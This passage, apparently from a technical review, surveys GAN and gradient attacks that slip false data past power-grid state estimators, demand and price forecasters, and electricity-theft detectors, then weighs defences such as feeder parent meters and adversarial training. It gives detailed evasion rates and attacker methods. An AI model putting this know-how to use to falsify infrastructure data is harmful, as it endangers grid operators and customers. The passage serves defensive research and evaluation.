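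The same experiment shows how much a learned detector depends on its training examples. Liu, Wu and Liu trained three detectors on classical false data and then tested them on the GAN's attacks. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1. All three detectors scored at least 0.96 on the classical attacks. On the GAN's attacks, two scored 0 on both networks and the third scored 0.56.

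Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, repeated the comparison with five detectors and attacks that did not use GANs. Four of the five scored 0.989 or more on classical attacks but missed every learned attack. Even a detector trained on the learned attack fell from 0.75 on the original network to 0 when the operator switched lines in or out, because the new layout changed the normal measurements so much that its training no longer applied. A two-sided test on the size of the residual, which the estimator recalculates for the current layout, stayed at about 0.97.

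Both preprints used simulated meter errors. When the errors of different meters were correlated, the two-sided test's detection rate fell to 70% in one preprint and its F1 score fell to about 0.64 in the other. Its performance on a real grid would depend on how well the operator knows the meters' errors.

### A GAN that controls only some of the sensors

Most intruders would have a harder task than an attacker who can replace every measurement. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested attacks with partial access in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. They simulated a 300-bus network with 69 generators and sensors at 87 of the buses. The hourly demand came from a year of records from PJM, which runs a large regional grid in the United States, but they had to invent how it was spread across the buses.

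The attacker controlled 9, 26 or 52 of the 87 sensor sites (about 10%, 30% or 60%), or all of them. The attacker could read past and present values from those sites and change them, but had no access to the others, and did not know the network's layout, the operator's estimator or the detectors. The GAN learned approximate relations between voltages and power flows from the past values, which helped keep its false values roughly consistent.

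The attacker faced ten learned detectors and the residual tests. Islam and colleagues trained the detectors on labelled examples of eight kinds of attack, including the new one. This made the comparison demanding for the attacker, because the training data included examples of the attacks to be detected. They set each detector's threshold to give a false alarm in about 5% of normal hours.

The new GAN still evaded the learned detectors 84.28% of the time on average. Islam and colleagues also measured misperceived load, which is the sum of the absolute errors in estimated demand at each bus, divided by the true total demand. It averaged 22.31%.

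| Sensor sites under the attacker's control | Evasion rate, average of ten learned detectors | Evasion rate, chi-square residual test | Misperceived load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (10%) | 82.4% | 82.5% | 16.1% |
| 26 (30%) | 87.9% | 86.8% | 19.7% |
| 52 (60%) | 88.6% | 87.9% | 22.8% |
| 87 (100%) | 78.3% | 76.7% | 30.6% |

The error in the estimate always grew as the GAN gained control of more sensors, but the GAN was worst at evading the detectors when it controlled all of them.

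These evasion rates are measured per hour, not per attack, just as recall on the water networks was measured per time step. A detector that misses 84% of falsified hours still raises about four alarms in a day of continuous attack, compared with just over one on a normal day. An operator who tracks the daily count could notice the increase within days.

An attacker could also often pass the residual tests without any knowledge of the grid. Random changes to the compromised readings that ignored physics passed the largest-residual test 44% to 57% of the time, though the changes varied in size and some were presumably too small to matter. The new GAN passed the same test 86% of the time, so using knowledge of the grid helped.

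### Why the earlier GANs failed

Islam and colleagues compared the new GAN with seven other attacks, three of which also used GANs. Most of the learned detectors caught two of these earlier GAN attacks almost every time. One evaded practically no detector at any level of access. The other, a version of the combined GAN and autoencoder that Liu, Wu and Liu tested, evaded the detectors in almost no hours when the attacker had partial access and in 11.71% of hours when the attacker controlled every sensor. The third earlier GAN attack evaded detection in about 1% to 19% of hours, depending on the detector and the attacker's level of access.

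False readings from the combined GAN and autoencoder passed the chi-square test 95.80% of the time when the attacker controlled every sensor, but never when the attacker controlled only some. The model generates a complete set of measurements that agree with one another, and part of that set conflicts with the true readings from the other sensors. Replay attacks on the water networks often failed for the same reason when the attacker controlled only some of the sensors.

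The attack did poorly against the learned detectors that Islam and colleagues tested, which seems to contradict Liu, Wu and Liu, whose detectors mostly missed it. Training probably explains much of the difference. Liu, Wu and Liu trained their detectors only on classical false data, while Islam and colleagues included this attack in their training data. The networks also differed. In addition, Islam and colleagues built their own versions of the earlier attacks and adapted them to partial access, which some were not designed for, so the original versions might have done better or worse.

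Three of the ten detectors were physics-informed, meaning they also received a measure of how well the readings satisfied the AC equations. This made them much harder to evade with most attacks. One of the standard detectors was a graph network, a neural network that follows the layout of the grid. Random changes evaded it in 90% of hours, but evaded its physics-informed version in only 5%. For an attack that used the gradients of a substitute detector, the rate fell from 90% to 12%. For the new GAN, it fell only from 87% to 81%.

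The new GAN evaded the strongest physics-informed detector 73.80% of the time, while the seven rival attacks evaded it about 2% of the time on average. Islam and colleagues suggest that the GAN passed the residual tests because it uses approximate power-flow relations. These may also have helped it evade the physics-informed detectors, because its false values roughly satisfy the relations that those detectors check. If so, detectors that check the physics more closely could catch more of its attacks, since the GAN's relations are simpler than the AC equations.

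Islam and colleagues did not report a two-sided residual test. Their GAN adds a change to the true readings instead of replacing them, so much of the meters' random error should remain. Their attack may therefore not produce the unusually small residuals that revealed the attacks on the 14-bus and 118-bus networks.

The overall score for each attack is its misperceived load multiplied by its evasion rate. The new GAN averaged 18.69% and the best rival 5.61%. An attack can score well by causing implausibly large errors. When the attacker controlled every sensor, the combined GAN and autoencoder scored 22.40%, close to the new GAN's 23.93%, although the detectors flagged it in 88% of hours. Its score was high because its false readings implied errors in the estimated load of almost twice the grid's total demand. The separate figures for evasion and misperceived load are more informative.

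### How far the 300-bus result reaches

Misperceived load can be large even when the estimate of total demand is accurate, because overestimates and underestimates both add to it. If two towns each use 50 megawatts (MW) and the estimate gives 60 for one and 40 for the other, the errors add up to 20 MW, or 20% of the total, even though the estimate has only assigned 10 MW to the wrong town and the total is correct. The new GAN's errors cancelled in much the same way. They averaged about 4,110 MW when added without regard to sign, but the error in total demand averaged only about 30 MW. An operator who compared estimated demand with total generation would see almost nothing wrong. Any harm would come from the location of the errors, for example if the operator sent more power along a line that was already nearly full.

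Islam and colleagues compared estimates but did not simulate how the operator's software would change generation in response. They found an error in the estimate, which does not show that a line would overload, much less that an outage would follow. Liu, Wu and Liu also measured errors in the estimate, in a separate simulation of the 14-bus network. On the most affected line, a learned attack shifted the estimated flow by a median of 4.9 MW, about 16% of the true flow, compared with 0.3 MW in normal operation.

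The attacker is assumed to have considerable access, even at the lowest level. Each compromised site has two devices, a conventional terminal and a unit that measures voltage and current angles, which report through different systems. The attacker has to alter the readings from both every hour at nine sites, and also needs an archive of their normal readings. Zografopoulos and colleagues cite the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid as proof that intruders can cause physical effects through computer systems, but those attacks do not show that an intruder could maintain a consistent set of false measurements across many substations.

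The statistical evidence is thin for the most important result, the evasion rate. Islam and colleagues ran each test with three random seeds, or starting points for the random parts of the experiment. Misperceived load hardly varied between seeds, but the evasion rate did. With nine compromised sites, it averaged 68.6% against the strongest physics-informed detector, with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points, and the spread was about as large with all 87 sites compromised. Physics-informed detectors probably do miss most of these attacks on this network, but the exact rate is uncertain.

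The work by Islam and colleagues is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, and the same team built the grid simulation, the attacks and the detectors. They acknowledge that they used only one test network and one year of demand, and they plan to try others. The network's layout also never changed. A layout change ruined a learned detector on the 14-bus network, and it could also disrupt a GAN trained on old readings. Switching lines during routine maintenance would make those readings out of date.

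## What if the target is a forecast or a billing model?

A demand forecasting model outputs a number rather than an alarm, so an evasion rate cannot measure an attack on it. Researchers instead measure how far the attack moves the forecast and, in the more useful studies, how much the wrong forecast costs. An electricity bill is also a number, and the customer who would profit from falsifying it has physical access to the meter.

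The usual measure of forecast error is the mean absolute percentage error, the average gap between forecast and outcome as a share of the outcome. If a grid needs 8,000 MW, forecasts of 7,200 and 8,800 are both off by 10%, but their consequences differ. The high forecast leads the operator to pay to start generators it doesn't need, while the low one may leave too few running to meet demand. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry for price forecasts, and argue that forecasters should aim for good decisions instead of a low average error.

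### A few degrees in the weather feed

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) believed their paper, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, was the first study of the security of demand forecasting. They trained three neural networks on hourly Swiss demand from 2015 to 2017, weather forecasts for the main cities, and calendar data. The attacker could change only the temperatures, which utilities mostly get from outside services, and by at most 4°F (about 2.2°C).

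Neither attack used a GAN. In the first, the attacker trained a substitute model on past data and followed its gradient. In the second, the attacker estimated the gradient by repeatedly querying the real forecasting model.

| Forecaster | Error with true temperatures | Error, substitute attack | Error, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
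| Long short-term memory network | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The substitute and target models were trained on the same data, which helped the attacker. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack. Still, a 1°F change moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours, on a system with demand of about 6,500 to 9,500 MW.

Chen and colleagues then used the false forecasts to schedule a simulated system of seven generators, with a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. Forecasts that were too low led to load shedding (cutting off some customers because supply is short) on 19 of 70 days with the substitute attack and 22 with the query attack. On at least 60 of the 70 days, the scheduled generators could not increase their output fast enough. The paper gives no counts for unaltered forecasts, so it is hard to know how many of these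 failures the attack caused. Forecasts that were too high mainly cost money. On some days, the extra cost was four to five times the cost of a normal hour's operation, about $72,000 per hour.

Chen and colleagues left out limits on power lines and expected worse results on a system that has them. But a real operator can revise the forecast during the day, start fast generators or buy power from neighbours. The forecast errors are therefore better evidence than the load-shedding figures.

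A utility would hardly notice a 4°F change on a single day, but it could compare the feed with a second supplier's or with its own thermometers. That comparison would soon reveal errors that kept pushing the demand forecast in the same direction.

Weather data remain the usual target. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), which studies how false demand forecasts affect power restoration after an outage, also alters the weather inputs because they are more exposed than the others. It adds that forecasting models increasingly run on cloud platforms, where an attacker may be able to query them without entering the utility's network. The query attack is therefore more plausible here than against a plant's detector.

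### Wind, sun and other forecasts

Researchers have attacked wind and solar forecasts in much the same way. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) summarises several of these tests. Gradient attacks caused large errors in solar forecasts, and wind forecasts were most vulnerable when the wind was strong. In one study, researchers traced how false wind and solar forecasts affected the operation of a grid and found high economic losses and possible instability.

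Some of this work assumes that attackers have implausible access. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) objects that attackers in earlier studies could directly change either the forecasting system's output or the record of past generation. Someone who can rewrite the output doesn't need an adversarial input. The paper instead feeds false weather observations to diffusion models such as GenCast, which generate a forecast by gradually removing noise. The generative model is the target here rather than the attacker's tool. The false observations changed forecasts of extreme weather without significantly affecting the statistics of the input data.

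Weather forecasts also contain errors when there is no attacker. *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (2026) tested solar forecasting models with realistic weather-forecast errors in five US climate zones. Models based on decision trees were the most accurate with perfect weather data but lost accuracy quickly as the errors grew. An adversarial test on such a model should also report how much damage a random error of the same size would do, because only the difference between the two is due to the attacker's skill.

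Vulnerability also depends on what the model forecasts. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) tested one type of forecaster on several datasets, with an attacker who had to avoid a detector. The forecaster's average error rose almost sixfold on road traffic, from 0.012 to 0.069, but only from 10.6 to 12.1 on river flow. On daily births in the United States it barely changed. The comparison is rough because the detector settings differed between datasets, but it suggests that a result for electricity demand may not hold for, say, water demand.

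### When a bigger error does less harm

Kortmann and Cramer's experiment shows why forecast error is a poor measure of damage. They studied demand response, in which a factory shifts its production to the hours when electricity is cheap. Their model forecast German day-ahead prices from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. A white-box attacker altered these inputs with a gradient method.

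He tried two attacks. One pushed the price forecast as far as possible from its original value. The other was meant to make expensive hours look cheap and cheap hours look expensive. The first produced errors two to three times as large, but the second cost the factory more.

Suppose the true prices in three hours are €40, €60 and €80, and a factory has to run for one of them. If an attacker lowers every forecast by €30, the factory's operator expects €10, €30 and €50. He still picks the first hour and pays €40, so the attack does no harm. If the attacker instead reverses the order of the prices, the operator expects €80, €60 and €40. He picks the third hour and pays €80, twice what he needed to, although the average forecast error is about €27, less than the €30 in the first attack.

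Without an attack, flexible production saved the simulated factory between 3.2% and 8.3% of its electricity costs, depending on its spare capacity. Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person could overlook changes of up to about a tenth of an input's standard deviation (its typical spread). Within that limit, the factory kept about 90% of its savings. With changes five times as large, the upside-down attack wiped out the savings of the most flexible factory, while the attack with the larger forecast error left more than 70% of the savings intact. Those figures are for November 2024. In summer, even the larger changes did not eliminate the savings, because midday solar power gives prices a pattern the attack could not easily reverse.

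The 90% figure is encouraging but not a guaranteed minimum. Neither attack directly took the factory's scheduling rules into account, and Kortmann and Cramer argue that future tests should. They also judged by eye what a person would overlook. The attack sometimes produced solar power at night or negative wind generation, and they removed these values because anyone would spot them. A forecasting system can reject such values automatically. Zografopoulos and colleagues suggest also scoring how unusual the inputs are, and calling in an operator or switching to a backup model when the score is high.

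### Models that classify grid stability

Some grid models return a decision instead of a number. A stability classifier predicts whether the grid would keep working after a disturbance, such as the loss of a line. Neural networks can do this several orders of magnitude faster than a full simulation, according to *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019).

The effects of attacks vary widely. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, lists an attack that altered voltage readings taken after a fault. It cut a voltage-stability model's accuracy from more than 95% to below 10% when the attacker knew the model, and to below 20% otherwise. The review also reports that changes of 3.5% to generation and load misled a classifier that checked whether the grid could survive the loss of any one component, but on only 1.3% of test cases.

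*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* tested a classifier of the second kind with proofs instead of a GAN or a gradient attack. Its method can prove that no input within a given distance of a test case would change the classifier's answer. The paper found the classifier robust in most instances. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failed attack, but it applies only to the distances and the small network tested.

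Accuracy alone also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the attacker caused. Calling a stable grid unstable leads to needless precautions, but the opposite mistake could lead to an outage. An operator can check doubtful cases with a conventional simulation. If the false readings differ only slightly from the true ones, the simulation should still give the right answer unless the grid is already close to its limit.

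### The customer's own meter

A dishonest electricity customer already has access to a meter, whereas an attacker on a control room first has to break in. The customer also knows how much power he really uses, can try small changes over many months and profits directly from low readings. *EnThM* (Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) cites estimates that unlawful use can reach 30% of electricity in developing countries and that theft costs the US industry up to $6 billion a year. These totals cover every kind of theft, including crude tampering, so they are not evidence that anyone has used adversarial inputs.

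Learned theft detectors look for suspicious patterns in a customer's readings, and researchers have attacked them with both gradient methods and GANs. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI* (2020) used single-step and iterative attacks without a GAN. The attack started from random false readings chosen to maximise the stolen profit, then adjusted them until they passed the detector. This suits a thief better than making the smallest possible change to the true readings, which would save him almost nothing.

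Ding, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A GAN-Based Real-Time Covert Energy Theft Attack Against Data-Driven Detectors*, used a conditional GAN, whose generator receives extra information alongside the noise. They identified the data features that detectors relied on and gave these to the generator. The discriminator imitated a theft detector. They report that the attack evaded most current detectors. *Data Poisoning* (2024) describes an earlier GAN that also produced low readings that theft detectors accepted. Madhavarapu, in *A Generative Model for Evasion Attacks in Smart Grid*, reports that, in a test on real meter data, a generative attack weakened three classifiers designed to find compromised meters.

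An evasion rate does not measure how much energy a utility has failed to bill. Suppose a household uses 300 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month. If it reports 285, the detector may never notice, and 15 kWh go unbilled each month. If it reports 150, suppose the detector has a 60% chance of catching it each month, and an alarm ends the theft and lets the utility recover that month's energy. The larger theft gains 60 kWh on average in the first month but only about 100 kWh over a year, compared with 180 for the smaller one, because it seldom lasts long. *Quantitative estimation and interpretation of non-technical loss severity in smart grids* makes the related criticism that most theft detectors only label a customer as normal or suspicious, without estimating the loss to help a utility decide whether an inspection is worth its cost.

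The test data are another weakness. A well-known Irish collection of half-hourly readings contains no known thefts, so *Efficient and Accurate Zero-Day Electricity Theft Detection from Smart Meter Sensor Data* simulates them by altering honest readings with formulas common in the literature. A detector that recognises these formulas may miss real theft, whether or not the thieves use a GAN.

### Comparing the feeder with its meters

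A feeder is a line that supplies a group of customers. All the energy they use passes through it, so a meter at its head gives the utility a total that no single customer can alter. *Lightweight LSTM Model for Energy Theft Detection via Input Data Reduction* (2025) calls this the parent meter and subtracts from it the customers' reported use and the technical loss, the energy that the wires turn into heat:

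gap = parent reading − sum of customers' readings − technical loss

Suppose a feeder supplies four homes and loses 2 kWh a day.

| Case | Home A | Home B | Home C | Home D | Sum | Parent meter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings are true | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 42 | 0 |
| A reports too little | 4 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 34 | 42 | 6 |
| A also raises B's reading | 4 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 42 | 0 |

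In the second case, a GAN could give home A an ordinary daily pattern, but 6 kWh would still be missing. To account for it, the customer at A would have to falsify a neighbour's meter as well, and the neighbour may complain about the bill. The check also works when someone connects a wire ahead of their meter, which leaves no false reading for a learned detector to examine.

The check on totals cannot identify the thief, so in the same 2025 design a learned model then examines the individual meters. Running the model only when the totals disagree also saves computation. A thief whose readings look realistic might evade the model, but the utility would still know that energy was missing and could send an inspector.

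Small thefts are harder to find. If engineers know the daily technical loss only to within 1 kWh, the customer in home A can hide about 1 kWh of theft a day. The uncertainty is likely to be larger on a feeder with hundreds of homes. Gaps can also have innocent causes, and Banerjee and colleagues list recording errors and poor estimates for supplies without meters, such as street lights.

The main practical objection to extra meters is their cost. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (2024) also relies on "observer" meters alongside the customers' own, but Banerjee and colleagues consider an earlier double-metering system too expensive to be practical. In their alternative, each level of the network checks the one below it. A building checks its apartments, for example, and a neighbourhood checks its buildings. The check compares current use with averages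 from recent readings and from the same period a year earlier. This needs less equipment than a second set of meters, but a customer who has under-reported for more than a year will have lowered his own baseline, a weakness that an independent parent meter does not have.

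## Do GANs do this better than other methods?

In attacks on water plants, simply replaying recorded sensor readings worked as well as learned methods when the attacker controlled every sensor. A few experiments have compared GANs with gradient methods and other kinds of generator, and the GANs did not consistently perform better.

### Five ways to produce false readings

Gradient methods, such as the fast gradient sign method, work directly on the target model, or on a substitute if the target's gradient is unavailable (*Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2022). Iterative versions take several smaller steps instead of one and recalculate the gradient at each step.

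The alternatives to a GAN also learn from data. An autoencoder can generate readings from a random summary. A normalising flow turns random numbers into data through reversible steps, so it can calculate the exact probability of any reading. A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it gradually. *AdvFlow* (2020) describes an attack that uses a normalising flow to make changes that follow the structure of the data instead of looking like added noise. *NetDiffuser* (2026) applies a diffusion model to network traffic.

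| Method | What it needs | Work for each output | Variety of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | The gradient of the target or a substitute | One or more gradient calculations | Usually one answer for each input and starting point |
| GAN | Example data | One pass through the generator | May collapse to a few outputs |
| Autoencoder | Example data | One pass through the network | Tends to smooth away random detail |
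| Normalising flow | Example data | One pass in many designs, several in others | Training penalises it for leaving out part of the data |
| Diffusion model | Example data | Many passes | Usually wide |

The table describes general tendencies, and particular designs can differ. None of these methods produces outputs that are guaranteed to follow physical laws by default. Researchers who want to guarantee a relation between sensors have to add it as a constraint, which can be done with either a gradient method or a generator.

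### Gradient methods against trained generators

In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained generator could replace gradient calculations in attacks on time-series classifiers. Their generator has no discriminator, so it is not a GAN. They trained it to make a fixed classifier give the wrong answer, with a cap on how far it could change each value. They compared it with gradient methods on three datasets and three types of classifier.

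The generator was faster once trained, but the iterative gradient method changed more of the classifier's answers in six of the nine cases. In one of those six, it changed 98.9% of the answers, compared with 87.3% for the best generator. In the case that most favoured the generator, the generator changed 67.4% of the answers, compared with 11.3% for the iterative method and 36.1% for a single gradient step. Baronov and colleagues reported only the best of several generators for each case, which favours the generators.

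Baronov and colleagues also found that gradient methods often left visible jagged artefacts in the series. The generator's changes were smoother in some cases and more conspicuous in others. They suggest that a discriminator could make these changes harder to see, which is a reasonable argument for a GAN, but they did not test the idea.

In *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024) adapted three GANs and an autoencoder to attack three classifiers on four datasets, none of them from an industrial plant. An attack counted as successful only if it made a small change, altered the classifier's answer and kept to known relations between features, for example that an average cannot exceed a maximum.

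The Wasserstein GAN was the only GAN that raised the classifiers' error rates substantially. It came second on two of the four datasets, where gradient methods did poorly. In one case it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 32% for the better gradient method. A genetic search, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful candidates, reached 99% in that case and was best or joint best in nine of the 12 cases. On the other two datasets, a gradient method always beat the GAN.

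The three GANs also differed greatly in speed. On the slowest dataset, the Wasserstein GAN generated its output in 0.1 seconds, another GAN took 5.5 seconds and the third took nearly 30, about as long as the autoencoder. So an attacker can't assume that every GAN will be fast enough for a plant with readings every second.

### Twenty generators on three simulated grids

The broadest comparison on infrastructure data is *GenAI-FDIA*, a 2026 preprint by Mohammad Razzaque and Muta Tah Hira. They built ten generators from Wasserstein GANs, autoencoders, flows, diffusion models and combinations of these, then made a second version of each with an added physical constraint. The generators learned the distribution of feasible attacks. This was an easier task than the one Feng and colleagues gave their GAN, which had only normal operation to learn from.

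Razzaque and Hira used simulated data from three grids: a 14-bus and a 30-bus network under the DC model, with 2,000 samples each, and a 14-bus network under the AC model, with 35,130 samples. They split each dataset by time, using the first 60% to train the generators, the next 20% to calibrate the detectors' thresholds, and the last 20% for evaluation. The thresholds allowed false alarms on about 5% of the calibration data.

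On the 14-bus DC network, at least 86.6% of each generator's output passed the residual test, and 17 of the 20 generators had a pass rate of 100%. The plain diffusion model had the lowest rate. Razzaque and Hira conclude that every family of generator can defeat the test, although they also describe the threshold on this network as permissive.

By contrast, a learned detector that rebuilt sequences of readings caught all the output of 19 generators on the 14-bus DC network and about 93% of the plain diffusion model's output. On the 30-bus network it caught everything. But on the AC data, the same type of detector missed most of what the unconstrained generators produced, and the residual test caught nothing. The table shows how often each generator evaded the learned detector on the AC data. "Memory" means a component that processes readings in sequence.

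| Generator | Includes a GAN? | Evasion without the constraint | Evasion with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | No | 93.5% | 78.4% |
| Autoencoder with independent summary values | No | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| Autoencoder with independent summary values and a flow | No | 93.5% | 77.7% |
| Autoencoder with memory | No | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Diffusion model | No | 90.8% | 52.1% |
| Flow | No | 90.7% | 23.6% |
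| GAN | Yes | 73.9% | 25.2% |
| GAN with memory | Yes | 89.8% | 44.8% |
| Autoencoder and GAN | Yes | 51.6% | 24.6% |
| Autoencoder and GAN with memory | Yes | 93.0% | 47.0% |

Without the constraint, all six generators that contained no GAN evaded the detector more often than either pure GAN. Differences at the top of the table mean little, because a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would let through about 95% of normal readings, and an evasion rate of 93.5% is already close to that ceiling.

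The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of generator. The plain autoencoder never evaded the learned detector on the two DC networks but evaded it 93.5% of the time on the AC data. Razzaque and Hira attribute the 30-bus result to more distinctive relations between the measurements on that network, and suggest that the generators learned more from the larger AC dataset. The equations, the kind of measurement and the amount of data all differed between the DC and AC tests, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

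Close resemblance to the training data did not predict evasion either. On the 14-bus DC network, Razzaque and Hira added an isolation forest, a detector that flags readings that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. The four generators that evaded it most often, at 39% to 49%, were the four whose output was least similar to the real data by the paper's main measure. The plain GAN's output was closer to the real data but never evaded the isolation forest.

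### Mismatched units and reused data

Razzaque and Hira also argue that some earlier success rates are wrong. In the studies they cite, more than 90% of the output from physics-informed generators passed the residual test on 30-bus networks. They say the normal measurements in these studies were in "per unit", a fraction of a reference value, while the attack data were in megawatts. The averages were about 0.19 and 322, so the scales differed by a factor of more than 1,600.

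Such a mismatch makes the test's threshold meaningless. In the toy grid with three meters, a faulty set of readings, (13, 10, 20), had a squared residual of 7.5 and set off the alarm at a threshold of 1. If those readings are in megawatts and the reference value is 100 MW, they become (0.13, 0.10, 0.20) in per unit, and the squared residual falls to 0.00075. The same fault then passes the test. The opposite mix-up would make harmless readings fail. A factor of 1,600 in the readings becomes about 2.6 million in the squared residual, which is enough to decide the result regardless of the generator.

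The second fault in the same earlier work was the reuse of data. Researchers measured how closely the generated data resembled the training data, instead of records the generator had not seen. A generator that memorised its training data would therefore score very well without learning anything general about the grid. Evasion rates can also rise when the generator, the detector and the final test share data, so Razzaque and Hira used separate data for each.

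Their criticism is hard to check because they do not name the studies with mismatched units or explain why the error produced high rates instead of low ones. Better practice also did not always reduce the rates. They note that an earlier GAN, iAttackGen, was evaluated without a separate test set and passed the residual test more than 90% of the time on the 14-bus network. Their own Wasserstein GAN passed every time, even though they divided the data more strictly.

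Razzaque and Hira found that an error in how their own system applied the physical constraint cut the pass rate on the 30-bus network to between 2% and 26% for seven of the ten constrained generators. They write "eight" in the text, but their table shows seven. They give the pass rate without the error as about 55% in one place and close to 100% in another. This is a further reason for caution, because a mistake in data handling can evidently change a reported rate by more than the choice of generator does.

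Razzaque and Hira's abstract and results conflict in a similar way over what the attacker needs to know. They state in the abstract that attacks become less stealthy when the attacker knows less about the grid's layout, but in their results the generated data moves further from the real data as the generator receives more layout information. For one flow, the distance grew almost 38-fold. The figures for the residual test and the learned detector do not depend on this claim, but it would be unwise to use the paper as evidence that keeping the layout secret protects a grid.

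### Does the constraint or the generator do the work?

Islam and colleagues' physics-guided GAN evaded learned detectors far more often than the three other GANs in the comparison, and more often than a gradient method, whose evasion rate averaged 57%. It is unclear how much of this advantage came from the physics, because they did not test the GAN without the physical relations, and it also started from the current readings, which two of the other GANs did not use.

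In a cleaner test, Dyrmishi and colleagues took generators they had already trained and added a step that repaired any output that broke the known relations between features. This raised the success rate in 38 of 48 cases. In one case, the Wasserstein GAN's success rate rose from 31% to 93%, so most of its success depended on the repair. With the same repair, the other three generators reached only 28% to 32%, and the classifier already misclassified 28% of unaltered data. The results suggest that repair can turn a good generator's invalid output into successful attacks but does little for a poor generator.

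A constraint that fits the system badly can instead make attacks easier to detect. On the AC data, the constraint lowered evasion of the learned detector for all ten of Razzaque and Hira's designs, and for the flow it fell from 90.7% to 23.6%. They had derived the constraint from the DC model, which leaves out part of what the AC measurements contain, so the correction introduced regular errors that the detector had learned to recognise.

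Constraints also help attacks that do not use a generator. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) presents a gradient method that enforces relations between features and produces more valid adversarial inputs than other gradient methods. Its earlier version, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), reports that attackers must know how the features are related but do not need the target model's design or training data if they have a substitute model and similar data. If that holds for plants, learning how the process works is a greater obstacle for attackers than choosing between a GAN and a gradient method.

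To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test a GAN, a flow and a gradient method against the same detectors, each with and without the same correct constraint. None of these studies did so on plant or grid data.

### What one GAN shows about the others

A GAN is one way to train a generator, and results can vary as much among GANs as between GANs and other methods. On Razzaque and Hira's AC data, the four unconstrained designs that included a GAN evaded the detector 51.6% to 93.0% of the time, while the other six did so 90.7% to 93.5% of the time. Adding memory raised the evasion rate by 16 percentage points for the plain GAN and by 41 for the combined autoencoder and GAN. A detector that stops one GAN may therefore miss another, and one GAN's success is not evidence that GANs in general are the best tool for an attacker.

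The case for GANs is still good. The most successful attack in the 300-bus comparison used one, as did the best of the four generators Dyrmishi and colleagues tested. On the 14-bus DC network, the GAN with memory produced data closer to the real data than any other unconstrained model, including the flow and the diffusion model. Adding a discriminator to the autoencoder on that network cut the distance between its output and the real data from 0.236 to 0.035. On the AC data, however, adding one reduced evasion from 93.5% to 51.6%.

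A GAN also needs only one pass to produce a reading, whereas a diffusion model typically needs many. That speed could make a GAN the better choice in a plant that takes a reading every second, but Razzaque and Hira did not report how fast their generators ran. The slower methods remain practical for a grid that updates its estimates less often, or for an attacker who can prepare the readings in advance. A defender who tests a detector against only a single GAN may overlook an autoencoder or a simple gradient search that evades the detector more often.

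## Which defences work?

Most defences that catch more false readings also raise more alarms on true ones, and those false alarms are often the main drawback for the plant. If a detector checks the readings once a minute and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, the rate allowed in several of the power-grid experiments, operators get 72 false alarms a day, or one every 20 minutes.

Real attacks are rare, which makes the problem worse. If the plant suffers one attack a year, lasting an hour, and the detector flags 95% of it, the detector will raise 57 correct alarms and about 26,000 false ones that year, so about 1 alarm in 460 will be real.

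A common remedy is to raise an alarm only after several suspicious readings in a row. If errors were independent, requiring two in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%, or fewer than four a day. But an unusual operating state can last for many minutes, so the real improvement is smaller. The detector also becomes slower and may miss short deviations.

### Training on adversarial inputs

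Adversarial training adds adversarial inputs, with the correct labels, to the data from which a model learns. In its standard form, the training solves this problem:

min over θ: E[max over δ in Δ: L(f(x + δ), y)]

Here f is the model, θ its parameters, y the correct label and L the model's error. Δ is the set of changes the defender expects. The inner step searches Δ for the change that increases L most, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce L on that change. The model isn't trained on changes outside Δ, so the defence depends on how well the defender has guessed what the attacker will do.

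Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this dependence in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They first attacked a detector for the SWaT water-treatment testbed with gradient-based noise of two strengths, 1% and 10%. The strongest attack altered the reported pump and valve states as well as the sensor readings, and cut the detector's accuracy from 89.40% to 28.84%.

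That figure is a poor measure of concealment. Recall barely fell, from 0.86 to 0.84, while precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.96 to 0.12. The attack had mainly caused false alarms. Noise of 1% on the sensors alone left accuracy at 52.38% but cut recall to 0.53, so it hid far more from the detector.

Jia and colleagues then trained two more models, a neural network and a random forest, to tell altered data from original data. Half of the samples were altered, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The table shows the neural network's accuracy on SWaT.

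| Noise in the training data | Tested on sensors, 1% | Tested on sensors, 10% | Tested on all signals, 1% | Tested on all signals, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
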